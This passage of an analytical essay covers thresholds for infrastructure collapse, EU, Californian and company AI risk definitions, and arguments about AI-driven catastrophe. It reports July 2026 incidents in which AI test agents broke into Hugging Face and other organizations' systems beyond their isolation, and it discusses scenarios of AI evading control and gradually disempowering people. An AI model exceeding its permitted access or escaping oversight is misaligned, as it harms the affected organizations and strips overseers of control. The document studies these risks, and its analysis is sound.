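The equation does not include irreversibility. Even when x is close to zero, enough help later would start a recovery, so a long failure need not be permanent. Anyone who calls the loss permanent is claiming that enough help will never come and that nobody will ever find a way to lower c.

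Recovery might even start by luck. In *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population* (2015), only a few animals arrive at a time, but a rare large fluctuation can carry the population over its threshold. People can also change the system before they restart it. *Network resilience* (2020) describes first rebuilding a failed network's connections and then intervening to restore its activity. Once the rebuilding has gone far enough, controlling a single node can restore activity, much as one black-start generator can begin to revive a grid.

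The exact threshold depends on details that nobody knows. Ossandón and Castro Santis assume that arrivals taper off as the population grows, which raises the critical level of initial help to c²/4 = 0.0225 for the same c. The general result depends less on these details, since *Strong Allee Effect in A Stochastic Logistic Model with Mate Limitation* (2016) also finds that the threshold disappears when immigration is strong enough. A more serious weakness is that x gives equal weight to all parts of the economy. A country with 80 per cent of its economy working but no refineries might be worse off than one with 60 per cent working and all its refineries.

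### Evidence that repair depends on other networks

The model assumes that damage can weaken repair, and ordinary power cuts provide some evidence for this. *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks* (Danziger and Barabási, 2020) uses records of more than 5 million American outages in 2019, collected from utilities' live maps. For most utilities, the number of repairs rose in proportion to the number of outages 95 per cent of the time. In the largest disruptions, crews made fewer repairs than would have been proportionate.

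Repairs may have been slow because there were too few crews or because the crews could not reach the damage. Outages from a storm that flooded Houston in September 2019 helped to distinguish these explanations, since a shortage of crews should slow repairs everywhere, whereas blocked roads should slow them only nearby. Crews fixed over 95 per cent of outages more than 30 kilometres from the flooded roads within 10 hours, but 40 per cent of those within 5 kilometres were still unrepaired by then. This is strong evidence that the delay was local, although flooding may also have done worse damage to the power lines near those roads.

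Danziger and Barabási represent the effect as

repair rate = normal rate × (1 − α × share of the nearby support network that is down)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much repair depends on the other network. If α is 1 and 40 per cent of the roads are closed, crews work at 60 per cent of their normal rate. If all the roads are closed, repairs stop.

When each of two networks depends on the other for repairs, the model has two stable states for a wide range of repair rates. Either most things work, or everything has failed and circular dependence blocks recovery, which Danziger and Barabási call a "catch 22". The data fit the model best when α is 1, but the stuck state is an extrapolation, since storms slowed repairs but didn't make them impossible. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro and La Rocca, 2015) describes a similar threshold in theory, a critical probability of repair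 above which the system recovers fully and below which it abruptly collapses.

Danziger and Barabási also doubt that failures often spread back and forth between networks. Researchers often use Italy's September 2003 blackout as an example, but a closer study found that communication failures hindered the operators and prolonged the recovery without causing further grid failures. If this is typical, warnings of collapse should be based more on obstacles to repair than on how fast a failure spreads.

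### How the structure of the global system contributes

Arnscheidt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole world. In their framework, global catastrophic risk comes from hazards, such as a war or an asteroid, interacting with vulnerabilities in the system they strike. Amplification can then make the catastrophe much larger than the direct damage. For example, one container ship blocking the Suez Canal in March 2021 cost billions of dollars in lost trade. The researchers report a consensus that a hazard may start a collapse, but processes inside the system then drive it.

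They identify three trends that make the global system more vulnerable. More connections help places cover local shortages but also let large failures spread. They compare this to tying together 100 ladders that lean against a wall, which makes each ladder less likely to fall but means that if one does fall, they all do. In the recovery model, more connections would raise h after a small failure but could lower x after a large one.

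Another trend is the loss of diversity. If many countries rely on the same few crops or suppliers, one problem can affect them all, and fewer places have a working alternative. The third trend is growing dependence on complex technology. People who adopt a new method often lose the equipment and skills for the older one, which would raise c in the recovery model.

The framework also includes "latent risk", which stays dormant until conditions change. Suppose people cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. This would be safe in one respect while the spraying continued, but if a collapse stopped it, the planet would warm very quickly and the survivors would face a second disaster. A single x cannot represent this latent risk. Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not a complete causal model either, and it does not estimate how likely any of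 these outcomes is.

### Verdicts on particular events

The table applies the revised causal chain, in which collapse means the working parts of society can no longer repair the rest and nobody else supplies enough help. The last row is an imagined case in which grids fail on every continent, and food and spare parts run out before repairs finish. Forty years later, most of the world's cities still have no power or working government, though a few regions are rebuilding.

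| Event | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Severe disruption | Most organizations could restart their own computers |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Severe disruption | Restart succeeded before most stocks ran out, and neighbours had power |
| Texas outages, 2021 | Severe disruption | The grid stayed up and most of the country could help |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | Severe regional disruption | Outside supplies and crews replaced what the island lacked |
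| Influenza pandemic, 1918 | Global catastrophe without collapse | Enormous death toll, but societies could still maintain themselves |
| West Germany and Japan after 1945 | Severe regional disruption within a global catastrophe | Skills survived, and undamaged countries sent aid |
| Western Roman Empire | Regional political collapse | The western state never returned, but other societies continued |
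| Mesopotamian canals | Regional collapse | Villages could not maintain the network, and the state stopped doing so |
| Imagined worldwide failure | Civilizational collapse | Most regions cannot repair themselves, and the few that can are too small to help them |

These verdicts describe what happened, which can differ from how dangerous the situation was. Texas belongs in the same class as Iberia, but a complete blackout in Texas could have lasted much longer because its black-start units were impaired.

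The imagined failure is not an existential catastrophe on these facts, because a few regions are rebuilding and might later help the others. It would become one if those regions failed too and no realistic way to recover remained.

### Why the boundary is vague

Nobody can name the day or the number of deaths at which a long outage becomes a collapse. If a society has not collapsed after 400 days without power, it is hard to believe that one more day changes this. Repeating the argument for each following day seems to show that no outage is ever long enough to become a collapse, which is absurd. Philosophers know the same puzzle from a heap of sand, which remains a heap when someone removes one grain, although a single grain is not a heap.

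The boundary is unclear both because analysts may not know the facts and because the wording of the test is vague. In the recovery model with h = 0.018, an economy recovers if x starts above about 0.176 and sinks to 0.1 if x starts between 0.1 and that threshold. The threshold is sharp, but analysts could not use it in a real crisis without knowing x, c and h. Even if they knew every fact, they might not know whether 40 per cent of humanity is "much of the world" or whether eight years is "lasting".

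A range deals with the second problem better than a single number. Suppose reasonable people put "much of the world" anywhere between a third and two-thirds of humanity, and "lasting" anywhere between five and thirty years. An event that meets the strictest combination and also the test for self-repair, as the imagined forty-year failure does, is clearly a collapse. An event that fails even the loosest combination, as the Iberian blackout does, is clearly not one. A breakdown that affects 40 per cent of people for eight years falls in between, so it is a borderline case.

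Numbers can still be useful reference points. Stauffer and colleagues admit their figure for a global catastrophe, the death of 10 per cent of humanity, is arbitrary, but use it to convey scale. Covid-19 killed about 0.1 per cent, so such a catastrophe would be about 100 times as deadly. A planner who knows this will prepare for something far outside recent experience.

### What people can measure in advance

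Planners can find out whether a society is getting closer to the boundary without settling exactly where it lies, because they can measure several of the relevant quantities while everything is still working.

Stocks are the simplest of the four properties to measure. A government can count how many months of food, fuel, medicine and water-treatment chemicals a region holds, and compare each figure with the expected repair time. National averages can be misleading, because fuel in a distant depot may be useless to a hospital if the roads are closed.

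Whether a stock of spare parts is large enough depends on how many parts one event could destroy. Ten spare transformers are plenty if storms usually damage two, but not if a shared design flaw could disable 200.

Restart tests give evidence about c. A useful test cuts a power station off from the grid and checks whether the staff can start it with the fuel and communications they would have in a real outage. Planners should record how many units fail and repeat some tests in very cold or hot weather, when several units might fail together.

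The independence of aid is harder to measure. Ten neighbours may promise to send crews, but a single failure could stop them all if they use the same control software or buy fuel from the same terminal. Planners can trace these shared suppliers and stop counting on any neighbour that would probably fail at the same time. They can also use data from ordinary storms, as Danziger and Barabási did, to see which blocked roads delay repairs most. In the Houston area, flooded roads in the north-east of the city caused severe delays, while those downtown caused only minor ones.

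A network's layout also affects how quickly people can repair it. *Competitive percolation strategies for network recovery* (Smith, Pósfai and colleagues, 2019) simulated repairs to artificial power grids. Grids with many alternative routes recovered faster and at lower cost, and spreading supply over many places generally helped. However, with more routes, repair planners needed more information at each step, which would be a drawback if communications were down too.

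These measurements are more useful than waiting for a statistical sign that collapse is near. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that early-warning signals of sudden shifts in complex systems have often been better for explaining past shifts than for predicting new ones.

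## Thresholds in AI law and company safety frameworks

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to set thresholds because a duty to report an incident or withhold a model needs something to trigger it. Some triggers are outcomes, such as 50 deaths or a wrecked power station. Others are model capabilities, such as breaking into well-defended computers without human help. A company can test for a capability before it releases a model, but the test can't show how long a city would be without water if someone misused the model.

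### The EU's "serious and irreversible disruption"

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
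- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, a provider must report an infrastructure disruption within two days of learning of it, a death within ten days and most other incidents within fifteen.

The Act does not explain "serious" or "irreversible", but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets both words. Its examples of a serious disruption include an imminent threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also simply "disruption in social and economic activities", which would cover almost any large power cut. The word "irreversible" therefore does most of the work of limiting the clause. The draft lists five signs that a disruption is irreversible:

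- People have to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the failure destroyed specialized equipment that is not readily available.
- Water, soil or air is contaminated.
- Essential records, such as patient data, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them.
- A critical site, such as a power substation, is out of action and a replacement would take years.
- A satellite is lost and replacing it would typically take years.

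People could eventually repair most of this damage, so "irreversible" in the draft means something like "slow or difficult to repair", which is much weaker than the permanent loss that philosophers mean by the word. Some of the signs are also easier to meet than others. If a power company has to wait four months for a new transformer, the failure meets the sign about destroying equipment that is not readily available, but not the one about replacement taking years.

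Every sign on the list involves something broken, lost or polluted, so the list doesn't cover undamaged systems that stay down because each needs another to start first. A regulator could still call such a failure irreversible, since the draft doesn't present its list as complete.

The guidance would not bind judges even in a final version, and the EU's Court of Justice could read "irreversible" more strictly. But a completely literal reading would leave the clause covering almost nothing, which is a good reason for a court to avoid it. A provider that can't yet tell whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report within two days.

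### When the reporting duty begins

Lawyers and policy trackers disagree about when this duty starts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with certain listed uses, including safety components of critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

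Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026, has not changed. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* treats incident reporting as applying from that date for AI in some regulated products. The law firm Pinsent Masons, writing before the final text, listed incident reporting among the high-risk rules that legislators planned to delay.

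The later dates may apply because Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in a postponed section, and Article 73 may have no systems to cover until Article 6 applies. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A water-network control system that goes on sale in early 2027 and whose design never changes significantly could therefore stay exempt for its whole working life. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

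The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. Its recitals exclude AI whose only intended purpose is to optimize performance, improve efficiency or automate a task. A program that schedules power stations to save fuel might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even if a mistake in the schedule could black out a region.

### Systemic risk and the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to these models' "high-impact capabilities". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread widely through the products that other companies build on the models.

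This definition combines a capability with an outcome but gives no number for either. The Act does presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Training computation is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what a model can do to a power grid.

A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reports that the code names four systemic risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Infrastructure failure is not listed separately, but it could result from a cyberattack or loss of control. The code also lists traits that companies should look for when choosing which other risks to study, including cascading harm and harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse".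 The word "difficult" means that this trait covers damage that can be repaired slowly, as well as damage that is irreversible.

Companies with models of this class must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Their deadline for reporting a serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption is also two days, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused it is enough to require a report, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The timetable therefore implies that even an "irreversible" disruption is eventually resolved. The Commission's draft guidance does not cover this duty, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out, so a company can apply the guidance's reading of "irreversible" only by analogy.

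### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

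Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the casualty figures and the model's actions in a single list, which could suggest that any one of them is enough. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the law requires both. If a frontier model controlled a city's pumps and an ordinary error in its calculations killed 60 people, the deaths would pass the threshold, but the case would not fit the definition unless the model had also taken one of the listed actions.

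Legislators changed the wording several times. An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people and counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law has a lower casualty threshold but no longer adds up harm from a series of related acts. The earlier draft also covered damage to "rights in money or property", according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead covers damage to or loss of property. This difference matters for blackouts because most of their cost is lost business.

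New York's RAISE Act originally set its threshold at death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework's triggers are model capabilities rather than actual harm. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could introduce unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

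OpenAI tracks a type of risk closely only if it meets several conditions, one of which is that the harm would be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. This condition is broader than the EU's infrastructure clause, which requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible. A sudden blackout could meet OpenAI's condition even if engineers restored power the same day, though the harm would also have to be severe for OpenAI to track the risk.

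Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, figures similar to OpenAI's. Its later versions have relied more on descriptions of what a model could help people do, such as making biological weapons. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a level for models that give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". It doesn't define this level by a number of deaths or dollars, so the company has more room for judgement and outsiders have less to check.

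The table compares these thresholds by the kinds of harm they specify.

| Threshold | Deaths | Money | Breadth | Duration | Restart | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident | One is enough | No fixed sum | None | None | Scarce equipment counts, in the draft guidance | Required for infrastructure |
| EU systemic risk | None | None | Significant impact on the EU market | None | None | One factor in the code |
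| California SB 53 | Over 50, counting serious injuries | Over $1 billion in property | None | None | None | None |
| OpenAI severe harm | Thousands, counting grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | None | One of two alternatives when choosing risks |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" | None | None | None | None |

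None of them has a minimum duration. The draft guidance comes closest, since it mentions replacements that take years.

### Three failures under these rules

Three hypothetical events show how the thresholds work. In each, a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, which meets California's condition about the model's behaviour.

In the first event, a whole country loses power for ten hours. Five people die and the cost is $2 billion, nearly all of it in lost business. In the second, the attack destroys a water treatment plant that serves half a million people. Rebuilding takes two years and costs $600 million, but tankers and temporary pipes keep everyone supplied and nobody is seriously hurt. The third event is the three-month worldwide grid failure from the earlier test cases. It causes 200,000 early deaths and, in this version, does little damage to equipment.

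| Threshold | Ten-hour blackout | Destroyed water plant | Worldwide failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU infrastructure clause | No, because power came back | Yes, because the plant needs rebuilding | Unclear, because little is broken |
| EU clause on death or serious harm to health | Yes | No | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Probably not | No, on either figure | Yes |
| OpenAI severe harm | No | No | Yes |
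| Civilizational collapse | No | No | No, if power returns and societies recover |

The EU's infrastructure clause applies more clearly to one water plant than to a worldwide failure, because the draft guidance concentrates on physical damage. The uncertainty would make little practical difference, since the deaths alone would require a report. In California, whether the blackout meets the threshold depends on whether a court would count lost business as lost property. If it did, the $2 billion cost would be enough.

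The cause of a failure can matter as much as its size. If thousands of small errors by different companies' models caused the worldwide failure, it might not count as "a single incident" under California law, and perhaps none of the models would have done anything on the list.

### Why the figures are so low

The law's casualty and damage figures are far below any threshold for collapse. California's figure of 50 people is one sixteen-millionth of 800 million deaths, or 10 per cent of humanity, and its $1 billion in damage equals about five minutes of world output. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars equals roughly one day of world output. Chin sets a much higher threshold than these, defining catastrophic risk as the risk of harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order.

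Low thresholds make sense if the aim is to act early. The European Commission describes incident reporting as partly an early warning system, which should let authorities notice harmful patterns while they can still act on them. If the duty to report began only at collapse, there might be no authority left to respond. Capability thresholds can give even earlier warning because they can be crossed before anyone is hurt.

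An outcome threshold is harder to apply in advance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that many possible AI disasters are ones nobody has imagined, so analysts cannot list them or estimate their probability. This is a problem for California's definition, since a company can hardly assess a "foreseeable" risk it has not thought of. The paper suggests that some experts write detailed disaster scenarios while insurers separately estimate each one's likelihood and cost. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one recent exercise, they were asked to estimate their losses from an imagined car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

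A different objection is that a threshold for single incidents misses losses that are slow or widely spread. Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss by time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of incidents so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. California's dollar threshold applies to each Z separately, but society bears the total loss, X. If 40 cyberattacks on local utilities each destroyed $100 million of property, the total loss would be $4 billion, but no single attack would reach the threshold. The earlier draft's "course of conduct" wording might have covered the attacks if they were related.

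A threshold for single incidents does make clear which company has to act. No developer can keep a running total of losses from every other developer's models, though a government could. Chin also describes harms that arise when several AI systems interact and that nobody can trace to one of them. The gradual loss of manual skills to automation might produce no incident to report for years.

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has the wording closest to a test for collapse. Its list of harms includes disruption that "may test or exceed" a community's capacity to cope using its own resources. *AI Act Incident Notification* compares this list with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which has no equivalent wording. The OECD's test is similar to asking whether a society can still repair itself, but it can apply to one small town as well as to the whole world.

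### Serious outages that people repair

The EU's infrastructure clause could exclude some very large outages. If a high-risk AI system had caused the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, the disruption would clearly have been serious, but probably not irreversible even under the draft guidance, because nobody had to rebuild anything. Puerto Rico's blackout after Hurricane Maria probably would have counted as irreversible, because crews had to rebuild much of the grid.

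Other parts of the definition would still cover many repaired outages. One death is enough, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. During the 2025 Iberian blackout, three members of a family in Galicia reportedly died from generator fumes. If an AI malfunction had caused the blackout, the system's provider would arguably have had to report those deaths. The duty to report a national blackout might therefore depend on a single household accident, which is a strange result.

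The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, closes some of the gap by requiring operators of essential services to report incidents that cause or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) warns that an operator might have to report the same event under several laws. But Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* explains that in sectors with equivalent rules, the AI Act would require reports only for violations of fundamental rights. The two accounts may apply to different companies. A utility that provides its own AI might report only under NIS2, while an outside supplier that NIS2 does not cover would still have to report under the AI Act if the disruption was irreversible.

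NIS2 reports go to cybersecurity authorities and cover service failures regardless of whether AI caused them. An AI regulator might therefore never learn about a fault that crews repaired in ten hours, even though the same fault could wreck equipment the next time.

One way to fix this is to use the OECD's definitions. As the European Commission quotes them, any disruption of critical infrastructure is an "AI incident", and only a serious and irreversible one is a "serious AI incident". The EU could keep its two-day deadline for the worst cases and allow a longer one for large disruptions that people have already repaired. Regulators would then have more reports to read, and some would duplicate those filed under NIS2.

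## Which threshold the arguments about AI and infrastructure depend on

Laws and company frameworks act on damage far below collapse, but some writers argue that AI could end civilization by disabling or weakening its infrastructure. CNAS (2024) asked companies, officials and journalists to distinguish clearly between catastrophic and existential risks from AI. Splitting the argument into four premises makes this easier, because each premise concerns a different property of the failure:

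1. **Breadth.** AI systems that many organizations share, or attacks that use AI, disable infrastructure over much of the world.
2. **Duration.** The disruption outlasts stocks of food, fuel and other essentials.
3. **Restart.** People cannot restart the stopped systems with what they have left.
4. **Permanence.** The lost capacities never return.

An infrastructure failure that is only widespread causes a severe disruption. If stored supplies also run out, the disruption will probably become a global catastrophe. If people also can't restart what has stopped, civilization collapses. That collapse would be existential only if it were permanent.

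The premises are not independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outage has a 1 in 10 chance of being broad enough, that a broad outage has a 1 in 10 chance of lasting long enough, and that a broad, long outage has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in a failed restart. The chance of collapse is then 1 in 1,000. But an attack that stopped the grids might also disable the tools engineers use to restart them. If that raised the chance of a failed restart to 1 in 2, the chance of collapse would be 1 in 200, and engineers could not learn this from ordinary blackouts.

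### The evidence for each premise

The best support for the claim that AI-related failures could be widespread is that many organizations depend on the same AI models and suppliers. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that failures of advanced models could widely disrupt essential services and infrastructure networks. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) traces the risk to interactions between AI capabilities, institutions and infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international panel of experts, found that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

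The best objection is that infrastructure varies widely. Grids on different continents use different equipment and software, and access to a company's office computers does not give an attacker control of its power stations. But this protection weakens as more operators buy the same products.

Expert opinion also partly supports breadth. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which participants usually revise their answers after seeing what the others think. The experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5 per cent likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. For most of these risks, they named information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors. Information and finance could fail very broadly because they run on shared software, but people can live longer without them than without water. The survey measures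 what experts expect, so it can't show that a failure would spread that far.

The main argument for duration as the threshold is that the world's few months of food stocks would probably run out before people restored industry, as Denkenberger and colleagues point out. An AI-enabled attack could also last longer than an accident because it can continue during the repairs. Suppose an attack disables 300 substations and crews restore 20 a day, finishing in 15 days. If the attacker disables another 15 a day in the meantime, the backlog shrinks by only 5 a day and the repairs take 60 days. A region with a month of supplies would get through the 15-day outage but not the 60-day one.

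Attackers rarely keep up the same pace once defenders know about them. Crews can disconnect substations from outside networks and run them by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. Software faults also tend to leave equipment intact, which is why most organizations recovered from the CrowdStrike update within days. The evidence on duration comes from food models and from disasters that AI did not cause.

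A long outage might also be deliberate. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that governments could shut off electricity worldwide to stop an AI system they could not control. The power would then stay off until governments believed it was safe to restore it, even if engineers could do so sooner.

Restarting a grid depends on people having tools that still work. The best support for the premise is that operators increasingly diagnose and control equipment through systems that themselves need electricity and data links. The best objection is the record of successful restarts, including the Iberian one. Nobody has yet restarted a national grid after a failure caused by AI, so the evidence comes from drills and from blackouts with other causes.

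Willis and colleagues' assessment for the US government lists measures for response and recovery after asteroid impacts, nuclear war and pandemics. For AI, they marked the response and recovery entry "not applicable" because they were too uncertain about how a catastrophe would happen and what it would do. This is a weak reason to list no measures, since stored fuel and self-starting generators are useful whatever stopped the grid. Somani and colleagues, writing for RAND a year later, recommend emergency protocols for incidents in which people lose control of an AI system.

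Some of the preparation would be cheap. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that their proposed backup radio network would cost $5 million. It would have 10 large stations that can transmit across oceans and 4,000 receivers, each with its own power and a link to a printer. About 80 per cent of people would live within 40 kilometres of a receiver, roughly a day's journey without motor vehicles.

The evidence for permanence is the weakest and consists of arguments, simulations and opinion polls. The loss of easily mined fuel and of knowledge could hinder recovery, and Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that the climate might also become less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years. The trauma of a collapse might make later catastrophes more likely, for example by leading to global totalitarianism. These are reasons to expect a slow or troubled recovery, but none shows that it would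 never happen.

### What the 2026 incidents support

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Also in July, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests.

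These incidents support part of the breadth premise. They show that AI agents can enter real systems that nobody asked them to enter, and that hundreds can work on the same target. They don't show that agents could do this to equipment that controls electricity or water, or to many operators at once. No city lost an essential service in either case, so they aren't evidence that a disruption would outlast stocks or have permanent effects.

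The attack described in OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 is slightly relevant to restarting a power grid. According to the report, it took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If grid operators took as long to identify the source of an attack, they might hesitate to reconnect equipment that it could disable again. OpenAI contained its agents once it knew, which is some evidence that people can still withdraw the access they have given to AI systems, though stopping a test is much easier than removing AI from a working power company.

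### Slow erosion and a sudden trigger

Willis and colleagues allow that integrating AI into infrastructure could lead to collapse slowly. They expect AI to amplify other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and think it could destabilize economies and governments as well as infrastructure. One co-author, Benjamin Boudreaux, described AI at a RAND event as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe" that would weaken institutions and human agency. Willis and colleagues don't specify how long services would have to fail or what would prevent their repair, and they acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling. The safeguards they propose include keeping the ability to modify AI systems or roll them back, so the danger they describe depends partly on whether people can still undo the integration.

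*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" scenario, in which one superintelligent system overwhelms humanity, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative scenario, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken societies until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made people distrust the news, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other.

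The earlier model of self-repair shows how this could work. Suppose an attack leaves 40 per cent of an economy running. A healthy economy that needs 30 per cent to repair itself would recover. If slow damage had raised that requirement to 50 per cent, the economy would not recover without help, and its record of past recoveries would be misleading.

However, her example does not show that a weakened world would fall to "a modest perturbation", as she suggests, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be extremely dangerous to a healthy society too. A better example would be a shock that people have recovered from before, such as a blackout like Iberia's, but that a weakened society could not survive.

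She also considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the world is now far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good argument that a collapse would spread widely, but not that it would be permanent, since most economies returned to their pre-pandemic output within a few years.

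In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kasirzadeh's include only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to notice the harm and organize against it, which could slow or reverse the process. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way and describes citizens resisting surveillance, although governments respond with more of it. But she gives little reason why resistance would keep failing everywhere until 2040.

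Opposition would not necessarily make the world safer, either. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption might come from people's expectations about AI as well as from AI itself. His example is a sound bank that fails because customers believe it is about to fail. Similarly, a false rumour that AI had compromised the payment system could empty cash machines before anything had broken.

### Losing control while the lights stay on

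*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an existential catastrophe that could happen without an outage. Economies and governments serve people partly because they rely on people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of that output. If AI did most of the work, companies and states would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or content. Strikes and boycotts would lose much of their force. The paper compares this with oil-rich states, whose governments depend less on taxes and so can more easily ignore their citizens.

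This can happen without any AI system rebelling. If one power company cuts its costs by 10 per cent by letting AI make its operating and investment decisions, its competitors have to follow or lose customers. A company that later returns those decisions to people will have higher costs than its competitors. A law could require all of them to change back together, but the companies would lobby against it, and a government that depended on their taxes might decide not to pass it.

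Kulveit and colleagues argue that trying to fix one part of the problem can worsen another. For example, if the state gives an income to people whom AI has replaced, they become more dependent on a state that is becoming less dependent on them. The researchers expect the loss of human influence to be "effectively irreversible", because AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse orders.

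The best objection is that strong incentives do not make a change irreversible. Governments phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, although companies profited from both. The reply is that voters and workers had more influence then than they might have after widespread automation. That is plausible, but it implies that people can still act before then. The evidence is mostly economic theory and historical comparison. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure the change, such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major company decisions made mainly by AI.

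In their more extreme scenario, AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, and the economy might stop maintaining the infrastructure that people need to survive. For example, a grid might supply 400 megawatts to homes and 600 to data centres. If data centres then offered more for electricity, they might take 950 megawatts and leave homes with 50. The grid's total output would not change, so a performance curve based on that output would stay at 100 per cent. Most homes would have no power, but engineers would have nothing to restart.

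### The case for ordinary resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much less worried about sudden catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because organizations adapted slowly. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which would give operators time to find and fix problems. They also think defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

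Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt the breadth premise, and they expect societies to recover from the failures that do happen. They recommend making many institutions more resilient rather than restricting powerful models to a few companies, partly because concentration could create a single point of failure. Their approach would reduce the danger of many systems failing from a common cause, even if they are wrong about how fast AI will spread.

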